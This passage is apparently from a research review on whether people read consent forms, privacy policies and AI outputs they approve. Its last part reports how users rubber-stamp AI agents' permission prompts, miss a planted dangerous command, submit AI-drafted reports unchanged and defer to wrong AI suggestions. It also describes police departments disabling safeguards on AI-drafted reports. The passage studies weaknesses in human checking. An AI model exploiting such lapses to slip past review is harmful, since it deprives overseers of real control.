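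Education made much more difference than the form did. Among people who had not finished high school, 73.4% answered the randomisation question correctly, compared with 93.3% of those with postgraduate education. At clinics that always mailed the form to patients before their visit, 86.0% answered correctly, compared with 77.9% elsewhere. Adjusting for other differences between the clinics and their patients reduced this gap to 5.8 points.

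Clinics decided whether to mail the form, so those that always did may simply have been better organised. But the result makes sense, because a patient who receives the form at home can read it without a nurse waiting for her signature and can ask her family about it. Grady and colleagues call for more research on sending the form early.

### A shorter form with the same vocabulary

Grady and colleagues changed both the wording and the length of their form. A Japanese trial came closer to testing length alone. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Short and Standard-Length Consent Forms*, Matsui, Lie and colleagues (2012) randomly assigned 17 neighbourhoods to receive either a standard form of 10,459 Japanese characters or a short one of 3,602. Both forms were for a long-term study of health and genes in a rural district, and they had the same layout, number of illustrations and level of vocabulary.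 People received the form by post before a health check-up, where a researcher also explained the study for five to eight minutes.

Those who agreed to take part then said how much of the form they had read. Of those given the short form, 26.2% said they had read all of it, compared with 21.0% of those given the standard form. The share who said they had read none of it was 30.8% with the short form and 34.6% with the standard form. The differences were not statistically significant, and Matsui and colleagues concluded that the length of a form has little effect on people's motivation to read it.

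The trial was too small to support that conclusion firmly. Of the people given the standard form, 46.6% said they had read at least half of it, compared with 53.2% of those given the short one. With groups of 163 and 173 people, the true difference could be anything from 4 points in favour of the standard form to 17 in favour of the short one. Allowing for the clustering by neighbourhood would widen that range. A better-supported finding is that about a third of the people who agreed to join admitted they had read none of the form, although they had received it at home in advance. People tend to overstate their reading, so the true share was probably higher.

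Matsui and colleagues also asked 12 true-or-false questions about privacy, benefits and disadvantages. People with the short form did better on whether the study would later publish participants' names (98.8% against 90.0%) but worse on whether anyone would ever share individual results (84.4% against 95.7%). Two differences in opposite directions among 12 questions could easily be due to chance. The analysis covers only people who said they had read at least half of the form, but including everyone gave very similar results. How well people thought they understood a topic did not correlate with whether they remembered the facts about it.

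Unlike the START patients, the Japanese readers were about as likely to complain about the short form as the standard one. Among those who read at least half of their form, about 34% thought the standard form contained more than necessary, and 38% thought the same of the short one.

### Plainer wording at three lengths

Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues (2026), in *A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms*, did find a clear improvement in understanding. They randomly assigned 334 US adults to read one of three consent forms for the same trial and asked them to imagine being patients deciding whether to join. The long form came from a real trial of a stroke-prevention drug, run by the pharmaceutical company Bristol Myers Squibb.

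Emanuel and colleagues made the medium form by removing repetition, shortening the sentences and adding tables of risks and timelines of clinic visits. A health literacy firm then replaced difficult words, changing "reimbursed" to "getting paid back", for example. The short form followed a two-page summary that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator, had proposed in 2024. Everyone then answered 14 comprehension questions without being able to look back at the form.

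| | Long form | Medium form | Short form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 7,080 | 3,941 | 1,376 |
| Reading grade level | 10.7 | 6.0 | 5.3 |
| Time needed by an average reader | 30 min | 17 min | 6 min |
| Average share of questions answered correctly | 65.7% | 79.3% | 69.3% |
| Understood randomisation | 57.3% | 73.8% | 71.0% |
| Identified the drug's most common risk | 31.1% | 68.2% | 57.3% |
| Found the form too long | 39.8% | 12.1% | 16.1% |
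| Wanted more information on procedures | 2.9% | 9.3% | 14.5% |

The medium form did clearly better than the other two. People learned about as much from the short form as from the long one, with no significant difference in scores, though the short form had a fifth as many words.

The medium and short forms have similar reading grades, so comparing them comes closest to isolating the effect of length. Readers of the medium form scored ten points higher, which suggests that cutting a form to three pages removes something useful. They also scored almost 14 points higher than readers of the long form, but that gap can't be attributed to length alone because the two forms also differ in vocabulary, sentence structure and layout.

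Emanuel and colleagues put a timer on each page to encourage people to read it all. Participants also knew that the researchers would test their comprehension. The scores therefore measure what people understand after being made to spend time on a text, not whether they would have chosen to read it. Participants in the online studies described earlier spent an average of about 35 seconds on a consent form. In that time, an average reader would read 2% of the long form, less than 4% of the medium one and 10% of the short one. Without the timers, the medium form might well have lost its lead.

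The participants were also healthy people with no real decision to make. A patient might read more carefully because the risks would be her own, or less carefully if she were ill and frightened. Tam and colleagues found that critically ill patients were less likely to understand what kind of study they had joined or be able to name a risk.

### Why the trials disagree

One likely reason is that the teams simplified the language by different amounts. In START, Grady and colleagues lowered the reading grade only from 10.3 to 9.2, barely more than the formula's margin of error. Emanuel and colleagues lowered it by almost five grades. START is therefore good evidence about making a form much shorter and only slightly plainer, but it can't show how a really plain form would affect patients.

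Grady and colleagues wanted to go further, but sponsors and review committees worried about breaking regulations and giving patients less information. Emanuel and colleagues recruited healthy volunteers partly to avoid this problem. Ethics committees often require forms for real patients to include their own standard paragraphs, which average 463 words at an eleventh-grade reading level. A very plain form is easiest to test on people who aren't making a real decision, so its effect on actual patients remains uncertain.

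Missing detail may also cancel out some of the benefit of simpler language. Emanuel and colleagues' short form used language about as plain as the medium one's, but its readers did significantly worse on three of the 14 questions and significantly better on none. They were also the most likely to want more information about the study's procedures.

Shortening the START consent form removed an explanation as well as repetition. According to the standard form, a patient who struggles to take her medicines as directed may find that the virus becomes resistant to them. The concise form lists trouble keeping to a schedule and drug resistance as separate risks, without connecting them. The standard risk section also includes the risk that someone at home or work could notice the medicines and discover that the patient has HIV, which the concise risk section leaves out. A patient could answer the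 multiple-choice questions correctly without knowing either fact, so equal scores don't mean that the two groups learned the same things.

Drafters can also emphasise the important facts without deleting the rest. Relias Media's *Participants Retained Information Best From Highlighted Informed Consent Form* describes a 2019 trial by Yu, Fischhoff and Krishnamurti in adults with asthma. Patients retained more of the relevant information when the form highlighted what mattered for deciding whether to enrol than when it used other designs.

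Conversations with staff probably explain part of the disagreement too. About 46% of the START participants attended clinics that usually spent an hour or more explaining the trial, whereas Emanuel and colleagues' participants had only the form. If staff have already taught most patients the main facts, a better form can help only the rest.

Some invented numbers show how large this effect could be. Suppose that staff teach 75% of patients how chance decides their treatment. Among the remaining 25%, half of those who read the form learn it from there. If half of all patients read a long form, the share who understand is:

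75% + 25% × 0.5 × 0.5 = 81.25%

Now suppose that a shorter form persuades 70% of patients to read it:

75% + 25% × 0.7 × 0.5 = 83.75%

The improvement is only 2.5 points, too small to distinguish from no effect in START. If nobody explained the trial and only 25% of people knew about randomisation beforehand, the same change in reading would raise the share who knew about it afterwards from 43.75% to 51.25%, an improvement of 7.5 points. A better form therefore helps most when people have no other source of information.

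*Improving understanding in the research informed consent process* (Nishimura, Carey and colleagues, 2013) reviewed randomised trials of 54 methods of improving consent. According to Grady and colleagues, the review identified longer discussions and modified forms as the most promising.

Adapting the whole consent process to local people can have a much larger effect than the START forms did. *Cluster randomized trial assessing the effects of rapid ethical assessment* reports an experiment in northern Ethiopia. In a rapid ethical assessment, researchers study a community's concerns and customs before recruiting anyone, then adapt the consent process to them. The share of participants who answered at least 75% of the questions correctly was 4.7% with the usual process and 43% with the adapted one. Understanding was so low with the usual process that there was far more room for improvement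 than at the START clinics.

### Consent forms that people are free to skip

Social scientists have tested changes to consent forms without staff or timers, mostly in low-risk online surveys. Perrault and Keating (2017), in *Seeking Ways to Inform the Uninformed*, randomly assigned 547 people to one of seven versions of a form, which differed in features such as line spacing, bullet points, bold type and diagrams. They found no significant differences in reading or comprehension. When they asked what would persuade people to read consent forms, the most common answers were to shorten them and highlight the important information. Perrault and Keating suggest removing the paragraphs that are the same in almost every form and keeping only what is specific to the study.

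Some people don't read even very short consent forms. Perrault told Evans (2019), in *Is ‘Informed Consent’ an Oxymoron?*, about an earlier study of his, apparently the one with Keating, that used forms of only about 150 to 190 words. An average reader would have needed less than 50 seconds to read the form, but about 21% of participants did not read it at all and about 69% skimmed it, leaving roughly one in ten who read it properly.

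In *Informed Consent for Online Research—Is Anybody Reading?*, Geier, Adams and colleagues (2021) tested six versions of a consent form on 576 people. Those who saw a highly interactive version understood significantly more than those who saw any of the others.

Most participants in earlier studies of this kind were students, so *Enhancing comprehension of online informed consent* reports a similar experiment on 749 US adults from a survey panel. Two of the six versions were interactive, presenting the form page by page with questions along the way, and both produced better comprehension than the other four. Shortening the ordinary form did not improve comprehension, and neither did writing it at a fourth-grade reading level, unless it was also interactive.

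Simpler wording can't help people who don't read it, so the failure of the fourth-grade version doesn't necessarily contradict Emanuel and colleagues' result. Their timers and the questions in the interactive forms both stop people from clicking straight through, so the wording can make a difference. The questions may also have given people practice for the test that followed, in which case part of the improvement would be better memory for those particular facts.

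Of the reasons people gave for not reading the whole form, about 21% concerned its length, 18% were that all consent forms look the same, and 10% were that the study posed no risk. One participant called careful reading "a waste of my time". The answers did not depend significantly on which version people had seen, so even those with the short version complained about length. They seem to have been describing consent forms in general, and many had decided not to read this one before they could notice that it was different. Shortening a single form may have little benefit while people still expect every form to be long.

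### Whether a summary replaces the full form

US consent forms must begin with key information, and Emanuel and colleagues argue that this is all people read. They write that participants given a short summary "routinely ignore the full-length ICF" (informed consent form) before they consent, and argue that the FDA's summary might therefore work better on its own.

They cite Perrault and McCullock (2019), *Concise Consent Forms Appreciated—Still Not Comprehended*, which used a 71-word consent form written for an online study about preventing sexually transmitted diseases. After the form, participants could continue directly to the study or learn more about it and its ethics approval. All 429 continued directly, so the true share who would ask for more in this setting is probably below 1%. The study included no patients and no full-length medical form.

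The result doesn't show that the summary caused people to skip the rest. Perrault and McCullock had no comparison group that received the longer information without a summary, and many people in such a group would probably have skipped it too. The Behavioural Insights Team's T-shirt experiment did include people who saw no summary, and adding one made no significant difference to how many opened the full terms. Perrault told Evans that the findings apply to online studies and that nobody should generalise them to all research. A patient considering a new drug has more reason to ask for details than someone in an online study, and can often ask a nurse.

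Participants didn't learn much from the short form either, although an average reader could finish it in 18 seconds. About a third did not know how long the study would take, 14% did not know that their answers would be anonymous, and 83% could not recall the risks. Some of what they missed hardly matters, such as the contact details of the university's ethics board, which 98% could not recall.

To find out whether a summary leads patients to read less of the full form, researchers would have to randomly assign patients to get the full form alone or with a summary in front, then record how much of the full form each group reads. Comprehension scores alone wouldn't show this, because patients who skipped the full form could still learn the answers from the summary or the staff.

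## What people say about their own reading

A survey can cover a whole country and every policy a person comes across, while browsing records and experiments cover only the websites and documents that researchers chose. But survey answers depend heavily on the wording of the question.

### National surveys

*How Americans View Data Privacy* (McClain, Faverio and colleagues, 2023) gives the most detailed recent figures for the US. The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,101 adults in May 2023, from a panel recruited by drawing home addresses at random, with a margin of error of 1.7 percentage points. Respondents said how often they click "agree" to privacy policies right away "without reading what these policies say". About 31% answered always or almost always, 26% often, 22% sometimes, 12% rarely and 6% never. Most of the rest don't use the internet.

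Pew Research Center's *Americans’ attitudes and experiences with privacy policies and laws* reports that in 2019, 9% of adults said they always read a company's privacy policy before agreeing to it, 13% often, 38% sometimes and 36% never. In total, 22% claimed to read policies often or always, compared with 18% who claimed in 2023 that they rarely or never skipped them. The 2019 survey also asked how thoroughly people read. Of all adults, 13% said they read policies all the way through, 21% read part of the way and 26% glanced over them.

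People who worry about privacy say they read only slightly more than others. In 2023, 52% of those who were very concerned about how companies use their data said they agreed without reading at least often, compared with 58% of the least concerned. That makes sense if they expect reading to achieve nothing. About 69% of adults called privacy policies "just something I have to get past", and 61% doubted that anything they did to manage their privacy would make much difference.

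The German internet industry association eco (2026) commissioned YouGov to survey 2,234 adults in January 2026. Only 8% said they usually read privacy policies in full, while 46% said they read some of the information and 43% said they normally read none of it. The association wants simpler privacy information, so a low figure supports its case. YouGov surveyed people who had signed up to its panel and weighted their answers to match the population. But 8% isn't far from the 13% of Americans who told Pew they read policies to the end.

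The official figure for the European Union is much higher. *Privacy push* (Trindade Pereira, 2026) reports data from Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, showing that 37.6% of internet users said they read privacy statements before sharing their data in 2025. The wording of the question probably explains most of the difference. The Irish statistics office's questionnaire, *ICT Household Survey 2025* (CSO), lists options that match the Eurostat results. People tick anything they have done in the last three months. One option is reading "privacy policy statements before providing personal data", which someone could truthfully tick after reading one policy and clicking through fifty others.

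A rough calculation shows how little reading the EU figure requires. Suppose everyone meets one privacy policy a week, or 13 in three months, and has a 3.6% chance of reading each one. The share who read at least one is:

1 − 0.964¹³ ≈ 38%

The 38% of people who said they had read a privacy policy could be telling the truth even if 96% of policies went unread. It could also be that these people read every policy and everyone else read none. The survey had no question about how many policies people skipped, so it can't distinguish these cases.

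Changes over time are more informative than a single year's figure, provided the question stays the same. CSO's *Internet Security and Integrity* reports that the share of Irish internet users who read privacy statements fell from 43% in 2023 to 33% in 2025. Over the same period, the share who restricted access to their location rose from 61% to 70%. This suggests that Irish users still care about privacy, but they may have found that changing a setting does more for them than reading a policy.

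### What students said, and what they knew

In their first study, Plaut and Bartlett showed 182 undergraduates a printout of the iTunes terms as an example of an online agreement, then gave them a questionnaire. Asked to choose between two labels, 89.4% called themselves "non-readers". The students also chose one of six descriptions of their typical behaviour. About 80% chose one that involved no real reading, another 16.5% said they skimmed the headings and maybe read a little, and the remaining 3% or so claimed to read at least somewhat carefully. Readers therefore made up 20%, 11% or 3% of the group, depending on which answer we use.

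Almost all the students (96.7%) classified "most people" as non-readers. This is weak evidence of how common non-reading is, even though people may answer more frankly about others than about themselves. A student who thinks that 60% of people skip the terms would give the same answer as one who thinks that 99% do.

The 147 students whom Plaut and Bartlett counted as non-readers explained in their own words why they didn't read, and some gave several reasons. Nearly a third mentioned length, and about 30% said that all agreements say the same thing. Just under a fifth said they had no choice but to accept. About 19% considered the terms irrelevant to them, often because they didn't plan to break any rules, and 19% said they didn't care. Nearly 13% mentioned the company's reputation. Very few said the agreements were incomprehensible, and hardly any said that a court wouldn't enforce them.

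The Germans in eco's survey gave similar reasons, but more of them chose each one: 66% cited length, 55% having to agree anyway, and 34% difficulty. They probably ticked reasons on a list, which is easier than thinking of them. German adults may also find legal language harder than American students do.

Most of these reasons fit the cost-benefit account. Longer agreements take more time and effort to read, and people gain less from reading if the agreements are all alike, don't matter to them or leave them no choice. But people can give a sensible reason for something they do out of habit, and someone who complains about length may be describing agreements in general rather than a particular one.

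Some of the correlations in the students' answers are more useful than the reasons they gave, because the correlations don't rely on students explaining their own behavior. Students who felt they had some control over the terms said they read more often, although the correlation was weak (r = 0.20). Those who did at least some reading put the chance that a court would enforce an agreement against them at about 75%, while those who did none put it at 56%. We'd expect both results if people read when they think it matters. Students who had seen more agreements were no less likely to read them, which is weak evidence against the idea that repetition makes people read less. Nearly all the students had already seen plenty of agreements, so the study could easily have missed such an effect.

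The students who said they read didn't know more about the terms. Plaut and Bartlett asked the students who used iTunes six questions about its basic terms. Readers got an average of 2.3 right and non-readers 2.2, although readers rated their own knowledge of such agreements higher. The readers included anyone who skimmed the headings and maybe read a little, and there were so few of them that their true average could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.3. The study can't rule out that careful readers learn something, but it suggests that students who call themselves readers are hardly more likely to know the terms.

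### Claims of careful reading

The 2026 trial of medical consent forms provides a better test of such claims. Healthy adults read a long, medium or short form with a timer on each page. Immediately after reading it and answering questions about it, they all described how they had read that particular form. Emanuel and colleagues report that 76.3% said they had read it carefully or very carefully.

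| | Long form (21 pages) | Medium form (14 pages) | Short form (3 pages) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said they read carefully or very carefully | 75.7% | 79.4% | 74.1% |
| Felt well informed or very well informed | 93.2% | 96.2% | 95.9% |
| Identified the drug's most common risk | 31.1% | 68.2% | 57.3% |
| Claimed careful reading but missed that risk | at least 44.6% | at least 11.2% | at least 16.8% |

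The last row is a minimum calculated from the others. In the long-form group, 75.7% claimed careful reading and 31.1% identified the risk. Even if everyone who identified the risk also claimed careful reading, 75.7 − 31.1 = 44.6% of the group claimed careful reading but did not identify the risk.

Some of these people may have read every page and forgotten the risk, since they couldn't look back at a form that takes half an hour to read. But people claimed careful reading equally often for the 21-page form and the three-page form, although the longer one takes about five times as long to read carefully. They may have judged their effort against what seemed reasonable for each document, so "carefully" meant something different for each. Unlike these claims, knowledge of the main risk varied with the form, and was nearly twice as high for the short form as for the long one.

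Claims about everyday reading are harder to check because nobody has timed the people who answered these national surveys. The claims may be roughly accurate when the text appears on the screen automatically. The 8% of Germans who say they usually read privacy policies in full is close to the 6% to 8.9% of online research participants who stayed on a consent form long enough to have read it. That range is an upper limit, since people can stay on a form without reading it.

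When terms are behind a link, people open them far less often than they claim to read them. In Marotta-Wurgler's browsing records, 2 of 381 shoppers opened the licence at checkouts that required them to click "I agree". 13% of Americans say they read privacy policies all the way through, and at that rate about 50 of the shoppers would have opened the licence. The comparison is rough, because it compares software licences in 2007 with privacy policies in 2019, but those differences could hardly explain a 25-fold gap. Some respondents probably exaggerate, and others may be thinking only of the few policies they remember opening.

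People tend to overstate their reading, so surveys give a minimum for how many people don't read these documents and a maximum for how many do. Probably at least 43% of German adults ordinarily read no privacy policies, and at most 8% usually read them in full. Surveys are also a reasonable way to find out what people believe about these documents. A person's claim to have read a particular document is much weaker evidence that they did, because most people who hadn't read it properly could say the same.

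### Guessing what unread terms say

Reading the terms may not matter much if people already have a fair idea of what they say. Ian Ayres and Alan Schwartz make this argument in *The No-Reading Problem in Consumer Contract Law* (2014). A customer who expects an arbitration clause and buys anyway makes the same decision as one who has read the clause. On this view, not reading harms customers when they expect better terms than they get, a mistake Ayres and Schwartz call "term optimism".

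For example, the photo editor is worth $80 more to the buyer than its price, and she thinks there is a 10% chance that the agreement contains a clause that will cost her $100. She expects to gain 80 − 0.1 × 100 = $70, so if she is right about the odds, buying without reading is a good bet. But if 90% of such agreements contain the clause, buyers in her position lose an average of $10. Her mistaken belief about the odds causes the loss, and correcting that belief would protect her just as well as reading would.

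Ayres and Schwartz propose that companies survey their customers to learn what they expect. A term at least as good as the median customer expects could stay in the fine print and still bind everyone, but a worse term would bind customers only if the company put it in a standard warning box. The box would stay short because it would leave out everything people already assume. Ayres and Schwartz tried the approach by surveying Facebook users about the site's terms.

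A survey about one site can't establish how well people guess what terms say in general, and other evidence suggests they often guess wrong. When Plaut and Bartlett asked whether online agreements let the company collect and share information about the customer, 61% of the students said no, although such agreements commonly do. Readers were no more accurate than non-readers. The students also tended to agree that the terms were fair to them. In an older Pew survey of about 1,000 American internet users, described in Research Live's *Half of Americans ‘don't know what a privacy policy is’*, 52% believed that a company with a privacy policy keeps all the information it collects confidential.

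Americans now trust companies less, but they may not guess any better. In the 2023 Pew survey, McClain and colleagues found that only 21% were confident that those who held their personal information would do what is right. Only 23% knew that the US has no national privacy law setting common standards for companies, while 24% thought it had one and 52% weren't sure. Someone can distrust companies in general and still wrongly assume that the law forbids a particular clause.

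Ayres and Schwartz want warnings because people are sometimes too optimistic, so these errors don't refute them. But the errors suggest that the warning box would have to cover some very ordinary terms, such as data sharing. The median is also a lenient standard, since up to half of customers could expect something better than the term that binds them. And if harsh terms became so common that most people expected them, companies could move those terms back into the fine print.

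The argument works best for documents that resemble each other. People who have used a dozen shopping sites have some basis for guessing the thirteenth site's refund policy, but not for guessing a new drug's most common side effect or which of three towns a consultant's report recommends for a clinic. A council member who skips that report might correctly assume that it discusses costs and transport, but she won't learn that the cost estimate leaves out staff.

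Correctly guessing what a document like this usually contains can't replace reading it, because the decision depends on what is unusual. The consultant could still use the idea of a warning box by putting the town, the cost and the omission of staff on the first page. But there may not be enough similar reports to show what readers expect, so the consultant would have to judge what the council needs to know.

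## How people approve drafts and actions produced by AI

When AI produces a draft, the person who approves it may be the first human to look at it. A council member who signs off a consultant's report without reading it can at least assume that the consultant read it. People also approve actions by AI agents, which are programs that carry out a task in steps, such as editing files and running commands, and can pause for approval before each one.

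### Single commands and whole plans

Claude Code is a programming tool in which an agent writes and runs code for the user. Depending on its settings, it shows the user a permission prompt before running a command. It can also present a plan for a whole task before starting work. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans.

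The 97% figure doesn't show how carefully people review commands. Suppose that one command in 1,000 is dangerous. A perfect reviewer would block every dangerous command and approve the other 99.9%. Someone who clicked "yes" without looking would approve 100%, which is only 0.1 percentage points higher.

The figure also leaves out commands people approved in advance. About 62% of users have at some point switched the prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts off. These users agree to commands the agent hasn't written yet, so they have nothing to read.

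The higher rejection rate for plans fits the cost-benefit account of reading. A user loses little by rejecting a plan, because the agent hasn't started work, and can get a better plan in return, whereas a software buyer who rejects a licence gets nothing. A plan also contains more decisions to disagree with than a single command does. However, a user can reject a plan after reading only its first line, so the 39% rejection rate doesn't show that people read plans to the end.

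Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to take part in a coding study that tested whether people notice a dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, with a margin of error of about two percentage points.

Testers refused the dangerous command about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% of the time after 50 or more prompts. We'd expect this if each harmless prompt made people less suspicious of the next. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Someone who clicks quickly gets through more prompts, and Anthropic doesn't say whether the timing of the dangerous command was random. Part of the decline may therefore come from which testers reached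 the fiftieth prompt, rather than from testers becoming careless.

Some refusals may also have had nothing to do with the danger. Ordinary users refuse 3% of all prompts. If the testers had the same habit, and a share d of them recognised the danger, then:

d + (1 − d) × 3% = 13.6%

which gives d ≈ 11%. The same calculation for testers who had already seen 50 prompts gives about 2%. At that stage, they were hardly more likely to refuse a dangerous command than users are to refuse a routine one.

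The testers, however, were not working on their own projects. A tester who noticed the command might have approved it because she had no files to lose, just as some people might accept an absurd contract clause because they don't expect anyone to enforce it. Developers would probably catch more than 13.6% of such commands on their own projects, but it is unclear how many more. Anthropic published the study to explain why it was replacing most of these prompts, so it had an interest in showing that people review them badly.

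### Drafts that people submit unchanged

In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) asked 71 students to look for failures in an AI shopping assistant, such as unsafe advice or invented product details. Each student worked for 12 minutes without help and 12 minutes with AI tools that suggested ways to provoke a failure, flagged possible failures in the conversation and drafted a short report. Students could edit the drafted reports before submitting them, but they submitted 150 of 160 (94%) unchanged.

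The length of the reports can't explain this. The median report in the assisted condition was 52 words, which an average reader can read in 13 seconds. But the students had little reason to spend even that long, because they had to find as many failures as they could in 12 minutes and a poor report would not have harmed them. One student said that when working with the AI, "i didn't spend much time actually thinking about it".

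The students may have left drafts unedited because the drafts were good, and a three-sentence summary of a conversation isn't hard to get right. Their decisions about which type of failure to record give more reason for concern. The AI tool flagged a failure in 275 of 310 exchanges, and the students recorded the same type of failure in 264 of those (96%). But Park and colleagues counted only 51 of the 310 attempts to provoke a failure as successful, so at least 224 of the flagged exchanges were unsuccessful attempts. Some of these may have contained a real failure of another kind, but some students complained that the tool flagged harmless conversations.

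The students didn't accept everything. Their severity ratings differed from the tool's in 19% of the flagged exchanges, perhaps because changing a rating is easier than rewriting a paragraph. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment on 2,784 people that supports this explanation. Participants labelling data with the help of AI suggestions were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort. People with a more favourable attitude to AI also corrected fewer errors.

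Physicians seem to take more care over drafts that go out under their names. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), three physicians reviewed 24 AI-drafted reports about how well patients were following their treatment. They changed an estimated 8.3% of the content on average and rated the drafts about as good as the reports they normally write, which take at least 15 minutes each.

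The physicians did not think the drafts saved them time. On average, they rated the time saved at 4.79 out of 10, where 5 meant no change from writing the report themselves. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to an "accountability paradox," in which physicians have to check everything, however good the draft is, because they remain liable for what they approve.

The study doesn't establish this explanation, though it is plausible. The physicians rated the time saved from their own impressions, which can be wrong. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients and found that measured time savings were inconsistent, although many clinicians felt that the drafts reduced their workload. Zhang and colleagues also relied on the physicians to report problems in the drafts. The physicians reported one minor concern and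 no critical ones, but the study would have missed any dangerous error that all three overlooked.

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, a larger study of routine care, found a similar amount of editing in notes that AI drafted from recordings of appointments. In the 960 notes with editing data, physicians changed a median of 9.0% of the words, and they left 14.9% of the notes untouched. Individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9% of words changed to 69.3%. Some of this variation comes from differences between specialties, as ear, nose and throat specialists changed a median of 34.4%, compared with 8.3% for family doctors. But a range this wide suggests that the amount of editing also depends on the physician's habits, not only on how many mistakes the draft contains.

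British general practitioners who use AI to write their notes differ in how much they say they correct. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey with 141 current users, 41% said they corrected nearly all their AI-generated notes, while 16% said they corrected 10% or fewer. About 44% said they found errors in 10% to 30% of the documentation. Doctors who correct nearly every note must therefore often be changing the style or adding details, unless their notes are much worse than most. As with other claims about careful reading, these doctors may check less than they say.

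The same review of 35 studies found that, in live trials of AI-drafted replies to patients, clinicians seldom used the drafts and nearly always needed to edit them before sending. The students did the opposite. Clinicians may be more careful, or the drafts may have suited their purpose less well. Counting edits can't show which explanation is right, because someone might leave a draft unchanged after reading it carefully and finding nothing wrong, or without reading it at all.

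### Planted errors

Researchers can separate trust from neglect by planting an error and counting how many people catch it. Anthropic in effect did this with its dangerous command. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a similar experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. Each image had a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

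| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of the ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The table probably overstates the harm compared with having no AI, because correct suggestions may have raised the scores in the middle column. Real products may also be wrong less often than 12 times in 40, and radiologists might catch an even smaller share of rare errors because they would probably be less suspicious. However, they might check more carefully in a real clinic, where a mistake could harm a patient.

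*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* provides a small test on full drafts, rather than the single rating the radiologists were approving, using an error the AI made itself. Among 50 drafted discharge notes, one recorded a splint and a dressing that the patient never received. Six physicians edited this draft. Five removed the false entry, and the least experienced left it in. This is encouraging, but with so few physicians, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 36% to almost 100%.

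The 50 drafts also left something out in six cases. When the same physicians wrote those notes by hand, they left out the same item 21 times out of 36, so most of the omissions probably didn't matter much. But reviewers may struggle to catch an omission that does matter because, as *For the record* points out, they have to recognise that something is absent, while a false statement is on the page for them to question. The same review reports that human checking reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%, so people can review effectively when they do check.

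People seem more likely to check AI output when the work is their own. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compared studies of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated advice. Nine studies found the bias and four did not. Many of those that found it used paid online workers, who had no stake in the task and earned more by finishing quickly. When experts did a task that matched their real work, the bias was much weaker or absent. This is another reason to expect developers to do better on their own code than the paid testers did.

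The mammogram experiment doesn't fit this pattern neatly, because the radiologists were experts doing a familiar task and many still followed the wrong suggestions. However, their readings didn't affect any patients, so the experiment doesn't show how they would behave when a mistake could harm someone.

Draft One, a product from the police equipment company Axon, uses AI to turn body camera audio into draft police reports. Stanley (2024) writes in *Police Departments Shouldn't Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports* that departments can set it to insert silly sentences into these drafts at random, such as one about a flying squirrel. According to Westword (2025), the officer must find and delete the sentence before filing the report.

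Most departments don't seem to want this test. Stanley, who works for the American Civil Liberties Union and opposes using AI for these reports, quotes Axon's chief executive as saying that "most agencies are saying no, they wouldn't use it". An officer can also pass the test without comparing the report with what he remembers. If he skims the page, he will probably notice a squirrel but might miss a sentence that attributes a threat to the wrong speaker.

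Without the test, there is little evidence of whether officers read the drafts they approve. The officer signs a statement that he has reviewed the draft and made the necessary edits. But the EFF (2025), a digital rights group, found that Axon's Draft One does not keep the original draft, so nobody can check what the officer changed. Axon also told one department that a fault had let officers bypass safeguards against submitting unread reports on at least three occasions. Marketplace's *Police departments are quietly disabling safeguards for AI-generated reports* (2025) reports that some departments have turned off the tools that show which reports AI wrote. An officer's signature on one of these reports is about as weak as evidence of reading as a ticked "I have read and agree" box.

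### How much checking is worthwhile

A reviewer may have good reason not to check everything, because checking takes time and most drafts may be fine. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) works out how much checking makes sense. Its only experiment used AI models as reviewers, so it isn't evidence about how people behave, but its analysis helps explain why the students and the physicians might have acted differently.

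Suppose that a draft contains a serious error with probability q, and that a reviewer who looks for an error that is there takes κ minutes to find it on average. Repairing the error takes R minutes. Missing it costs c minutes later, when someone has to deal with the consequences. In the first minute of checking, the chance of finding an error is about q ÷ κ, and finding it saves c − R minutes. Checking is therefore worthwhile only if q is higher than:

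q\* = κ ÷ (c − R)

The longer the reviewer has looked without finding anything, the less likely another minute is to reveal an error. She should stop after:

κ × ln(q ÷ q\*) minutes

In Lijo's example, an error takes 5 minutes to find, 10 minutes to repair and 600 minutes to deal with if it gets through. The threshold is 5 ÷ (600 − 10), or 0.85%. If 10% of drafts contain an error, the reviewer should spend about 12 minutes on each. If only 1% do, she should spend less than a minute. In both cases, 0.85% of drafts still contain an error when she has finished. Better drafts therefore save her time without making the finished work more accurate, until fewer than 0.85% contain an error and she should stop checking.

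The reviewer often bears only part of the loss from a missed error. Suppose her share is a tenth, or 60 minutes. The threshold rises to 5 ÷ 50, or 10%, so she has no reason to check drafts that are wrong one time in ten. A reviewer who bears the full loss should spend 12 minutes on the same draft. The physicians were closer to bearing the full loss because they remained liable for their reports, while the students had almost nothing to lose.

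Misplaced trust has a similar effect. If 10% of drafts contain an error but the reviewer believes only 1% do, she spends less than a minute on each. About 8.5% of the finished documents are then wrong, ten times as many as if she had known the true rate. A run of good drafts can create this trust. The radiologists saw ten correct suggestions before the first wrong one, and some of the testers approved 50 harmless commands before the dangerous one.

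### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

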